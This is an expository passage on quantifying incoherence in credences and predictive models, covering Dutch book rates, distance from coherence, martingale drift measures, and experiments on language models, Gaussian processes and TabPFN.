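Each measure has drawbacks. An agent that pays $1.01 for a ticket certain to pay $1 has an escrow of 1 cent and loses all of it, so its rate is 100%, the same as if it had paid $2. Counting tickets instead gives a rate of 1% at the first price and 100% at the second, which seems better, but it treats one $2 ticket as half the size of two $1 tickets that make the same bet.

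A rate can also miss some of an agent's errors. Suppose an agent will pay 10, 80 and 70 cents for tickets on three horses, exactly one of which will win. A bookie who sells it the two expensive tickets is sure to make at least 50 cents, or 25 cents per ticket. If he sells it all three, he makes 60 cents, or only 20 cents per ticket. The maximum rate therefore comes from only two of the prices. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares several ways to score the whole set of credences, and favours one Dutch book measure and a matching measure of distance from coherence.

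Schervish and colleagues also apply their rates to people who never post prices. Suppose a researcher makes one noisy measurement to decide whether a quantity is 0 or 1. She considers both kinds of error equally bad, but however noisy the measurement is, she uses a test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this test is the best choice only for someone who gives 0 a probability of about 0.76. If the standard deviation is 2, the probability would have to be about 0.67. The amount of noise is not evidence about the quantity, so she is in effect pricing the same ticket at both 76 and 67 cents. Her rate, using the sum of the agent's escrows, is about 8%.

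Graded measures may be most useful where perfect coherence is unattainable. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using them as a guide for uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

### How far the prices are from coherence

The coin bettor's rate per ticket is 1/6, which is also how much it would have to raise each price to reach 1/2. *Dutch Books for Language Models* proves that, in general, the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake equals the smallest ε for which changing each price by at most ε could make the agent coherent.

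If every price is within ε of a coherent one, then by the coherent probabilities the bookie expects to gain at most ε per dollar staked, so he can't guarantee himself more. The rest of the proof uses a theorem about two-player games to show that some set of bets achieves this limit. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) credits De Bona and Finger with a similar result for bets whose stakes have separate limits. The guaranteed loss then equals the total change in the prices, which for the coin bettor is 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/3. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures divergence from the nearest coherent credences without using bets.

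Because the bookie's profit is linked to distance, it is meaningful even if nobody bets. The true probabilities are coherent, so if a bookie could guarantee 10 cents per dollar, at least one of the agent's prices must be wrong by at least 10 cents. This follows however the bets would turn out.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* applies the measure to 15 language models. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, a model received the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 statements about the next day's return, each in a separate session. One set of answers gave a small fall 40%, a small rise 38.33%, and "a small fall or a small rise" 81.67%. A bookie could buy the two separate tickets, sell the combined one, and make 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

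The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, so on a typical day at least one of Mistral's 14 forecasts was off by about 20 percentage points. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

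GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it received all 14 questions at once, and less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Randomness explains little of its incoherence, since 95% of its answers were the same on all five attempts.

### The share of wealth a bookie can take

For an agent that updates, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, compare its current prediction with the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. These are equal if the agent satisfies Reflection. Let D be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The largest share of the agent's wealth that a bookie can take as a sure loss is then

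D/(1 + D).

Suppose an agent has $110 and a credence of 0.6 in A. It expects news that is equally likely to move this credence to 0.7 or to 0.3, so its average later credence is 0.5 and D is 0.1. The bookie makes three trades at the agent's prices:

1. Today he sells the agent a ticket that pays $100 if A is true.
2. Today he also buys a contract from the agent that pays him, after the news, whatever the agent then considers such a ticket to be worth.
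3. After the news, he buys a $100 ticket on A from the agent.

| | Credence rises to 0.7 | Credence falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays for the first ticket | −60 | −60 |
| Agent receives for the contract | +50 | +50 |
| Agent pays out on the contract | −70 | −30 |
| Agent receives for the later ticket | +70 | +30 |
| Net result, after the two tickets on A cancel | −10 | −10 |

The agent loses $10 of its $110, or about 9%. The bookie can't use larger tickets, because Reason and colleagues require the agent to have enough cash at every stage to cover the most it could owe on everything it has sold. After the three trades it has $100 left, which is exactly what it might owe on the later ticket. In general, an agent that starts with $1 and trades tickets of size *s* has 1 − D*s* left and needs at least *s* to cover the later ticket. The largest possible *s* is therefore 1/(1 + D), which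 makes the loss D/(1 + D).

No other set of trades guarantees a larger loss. Suppose some set guarantees that an agent starting with $1 loses *L*. Let *f* be the net payoff of the tickets on the target that the agent trades today, and let *c* be the most it could owe on those it sells today.

Every trade is fair when it is made, so L is at most the difference between the expected value of *f* under the current prediction and its expected value under the average later prediction. This difference is at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest values of *f*.

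The lowest value of *f* is at least −*c*, because even if the later tickets cost the agent as much as they can, it must still have *c* in cash to cover today's. The agent must finish with at most 1 − L, so the highest value of *f* is at most 1 − L − *c*. The gap between the highest and lowest values is therefore at most 1 − L, which gives L ≤ D(1 − L), or L ≤ D/(1 + D).

The agent would lose the same share if it made both valuations today. Someone who will buy a $100 ticket for $60 and sell the same ticket for $50 can lose at most $60 on the purchase and $50 on the sale, and is certain to lose $10 overall, so the rate is 10/(60 + 50), or 10/110. The same calculation gives the 8% for the researcher who always used a 5% test, whose two prices differed by 0.091.

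The figure of 9% depends on the rule about cash. If the agent could count the ticket it owns against the one it has sold, the bookie could use $1,100 tickets and take all $110.

### Measuring drift in a model's updates

It is hard to estimate D for a complicated model, because a limited number of simulated updates gives a biased estimate. Reason and colleagues therefore propose another measure, the incoherence ratio. They draw new data from the model's own predictions, update the model on the data, record how far its prediction for some target moves, and then start again from the original model. After many repetitions, they calculate

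Ψ = (average move)² / (variance of the moves).

If the model is coherent, the average move is zero, so the ratio is zero too. In the example above, the agent's credence moves by +0.1 or −0.3. The average is −0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so Ψ is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. For predictions about more than a single yes-or-no question, the method uses a distance between whole probability distributions.

The ratio doesn't measure how much money a bookie could take. If the agent's credence were going to fall from 0.6 to either 0.51 or 0.49, D would still be 0.1 and the bookie could still take 9%, but Ψ would be 100. Adding random noise to a model's updates lowers Ψ without protecting the model from the bookie.

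Reason and colleagues also give a test of whether a model is exactly coherent. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each simulated update, bets that the prediction will move in the same direction as the average of the earlier moves. The test rejects the model if the bettor ever reaches $20. As with Vovk's Sceptic, the chance of this happening against a coherent model is at most 1/20. The test uses only simulated data, so it can be run without waiting for real outcomes. However, it can miss small flaws. One approximate method had a ratio clearly above zero in all 30 trials, but the test rejected it in only four of them within 500 updates.

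The first experiment used Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown curve from noisy measurements. Exact updating is possible for small problems, and approximate versions use less computation by summarizing the data with a limited number of points. Each model started with 24 measurements and then updated on eight more. For models that kept the same summary points throughout, raising their number from 10 to 24 lowered Ψ from 0.124 to 0.012. The test never rejected the exact method.

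The next experiment covered eight real datasets. Exact methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero, while CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.90 on the three datasets with numerical targets. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network for predicting entries in tables, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets. But on all five classification datasets, TabPFN's ratio was at least about ten times that of a less accurate approximation to Bayesian updating.

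### Incoherence that changes a decision

Even a large incoherence can be harmless if it affects every option equally. Reason and colleagues call a model "action coherent" for a decision if its choice would stay the same when the decision rule used the model's expected later prediction everywhere in place of its current one.

Their main application is to models that choose which data to collect. One rule scores each candidate data point by the model's current uncertainty about a target minus its expected uncertainty after seeing the point. A second rule replaces the current uncertainty with the uncertainty in the model's expected prediction after seeing the point. For a coherent model, the two rules give the same score. But an incoherent model may predict that its uncertainty will fall whatever the data turn out to be, and the first rule counts that fall as information.

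In one small example, the first rule scored candidates A and B at 0.013 and 0.037, while the second scored them at 0.045 and 0.014. With a model that updated exactly, both rules scored A at 0.081 and B at 0.068, so A was better, as it was under the second rule.

Reason and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 100 simulated environments. In each, a model that ignored correlations between its parameters started with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. They compared the model's prediction error with the error it would have had if an exact model had chosen the data.

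| How the model chose its data | Extra error (log loss) |
|---|---|
| Current uncertainty minus expected later uncertainty | 0.270 |
| At random | 0.156 |
| Using the average expected later prediction | 0.008 |

The model would have done better choosing at random than using the first rule. The second rule does not always fix this. When the data contained much less noise, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were badly wrong, and the second rule did no better than random choice.

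In a further experiment, eight kinds of approximate model chose among ten batches of data in each of 1,000 simulated environments. The two rules disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Within each environment, models with a higher Ψ tended to have more distorted scores (average rank correlation 0.73). But Ψ did not predict the size of the loss from a disagreement. Across the eight models, the average loss had a rank correlation of 0.24 with Ψ and 0.90 with the inaccuracy of the original predictions.

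Two of the models had almost the same ratio, about 0.01. The rules disagreed on 80% of the first model's decisions and 26% of the second's, and the second model was much more accurate. The first model lost about nine times as much per disagreement.

### A bookie who sees less

The bookie in these arguments can trade before and after the agent receives evidence. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) considers a weaker opponent, who makes a single set of offers after the agent has received the evidence. He knows how the agent updates and how likely each piece of evidence was, but not which piece the agent received. He wants the agent to lose money on average, so the loss need not be certain.

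Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in A and is equally likely to get good or bad news. Conditioning would move its credence to 0.7 or 0.3, but the agent overreacts and moves to 0.9 or 0.1. The bookie offers it a $1 ticket on A for 80 cents. After good news it buys the ticket, which is worth only 70 cents, and after bad news it refuses. It loses 5 cents on average, and the bookie can increase this loss without limit by raising the stakes.

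Now suppose another agent underreacts, moving only to 0.6 or 0.4. The bookie could make it overpay after bad news by offering the ticket for 35 cents when it is worth 30. But the agent would also buy at that price after good news, when the ticket is worth 70 cents, so it would gain 15 cents on average. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that no menu of offers makes an underreacting agent lose on average. They also prove that every overreacting agent is exploitable, provided none of the credences that conditioning could produce is an average of the others.

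They suggest that this may help explain why people in simple experiments usually underreact to evidence. An underreacting agent can still miss out on profits. For example, after good news, it would refuse to pay 65 cents for a ticket worth 70.

How exploitable these two agents are depends on what we let the bookie do.

| | Underreacts (0.6 or 0.4) | Overreacts (0.9 or 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth by the D/(1 + D) formula | 0 | 0 |
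| Sure loss to the Lewis–Teller strategy, per $1 ticket | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Average loss when offered a ticket on A for 80 cents, without the bookie seeing the news | none | 5 cents |

D is zero for both agents because their possible later credences average 0.5. The three trades behind the formula use separate bets on A and on the news. The Lewis–Teller strategy also uses a ticket on "A and good news", which is why it works against both agents. Even an agent that lowered its credence to 0.3 after good news and raised it to 0.7 after bad news would have a D of zero.

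### Tests on trained models

The requirement that D be zero is a version of the martingale property, which requires that an agent's predictions not drift on average as it learns. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on language models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 results from a coin with a fixed bias and had it generate more. Since the generated results contain no new information about the coin, they should not change the model's predictions on average.

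Most of the models passed when they generated 25 further results, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 further results. In another experiment, which used numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not learning from their prompts by conditioning. They concentrated on short series because small errors can accumulate over long ones.

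*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for drift in language models' written reasoning. Another model rates how strongly each language model believes a claim before and after it reasons, and the score measures how well the first rating predicts the change. Suppose that claims a model starts out believing at 80% end up at 83% on average, and those at 20% end up at 17%. The score is the slope of the change against the first rating, 0.06/0.6, or 0.1. The paper reports this kind of entrenchment across models, prompts and subjects, including forecasts and reviews of academic papers. On questions with checkable answers, higher scores went with lower accuracy.

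If those ratings were prices, a bookie could buy tickets at 80 cents and sell them back at 83 on average, without knowing whether any of the claims were true. But he wouldn't be guaranteed a profit on any single claim.

A model's uncertainty estimates can be useful even if its predictions violate the martingale property. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) had TabPFN repeatedly extend a dataset with its own predictions, and used the variation between the results to estimate how uncertain a conclusion was. TabPFN appeared to violate the martingale property, but the resulting ranges contained the true value about as often as they were supposed to. The property is sufficient for the predictions to converge as the dataset grows, but it isn't necessary.

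### Does a measured Dutch book show a practical weakness?

Nobody can collect the 20 cents per dollar from Mistral Small 3.2, because it answers questions but doesn't accept bets. Someone who asks it only one question will never see the inconsistency. The practical problem is that at least one of its answers is wrong by a known amount, and the user doesn't know which.

The data-collection experiments give stronger evidence of a practical weakness, because the model did worse than random choice even without a bookie trying to exploit it. The results also suggest that a high ratio is a reason to check whether equivalent decision rules lead to different choices, but that estimating the damage requires knowing how accurate the model is.

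How often a bookie can repeat a trade also affects how much an agent loses. Consider two agents that have the same D when the bookie starts and that lose $0.10 of every $1.10 they own each time they make the trade. An agent that makes the trade ten times without changing how it updates keeps 39% of its wealth, while one that notices the problem after the first loss keeps 91%.

An agent with a low score can still be exploited. The agent that considered only two biases for a fair coin always updates by conditioning, so its D and Ψ are both zero at every toss, yet a trader can win unlimited money from it.

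This matters if developers use the measures to train models. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes Dutch books with limited stakes as a training objective, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* suggests rewarding models for the coherence of whole sets of answers. Neither method requires the correct answers. But a model trained only for coherence could get a perfect score by answering every question from one fixed and badly wrong set of probabilities, so the training would also have to reward accuracy.
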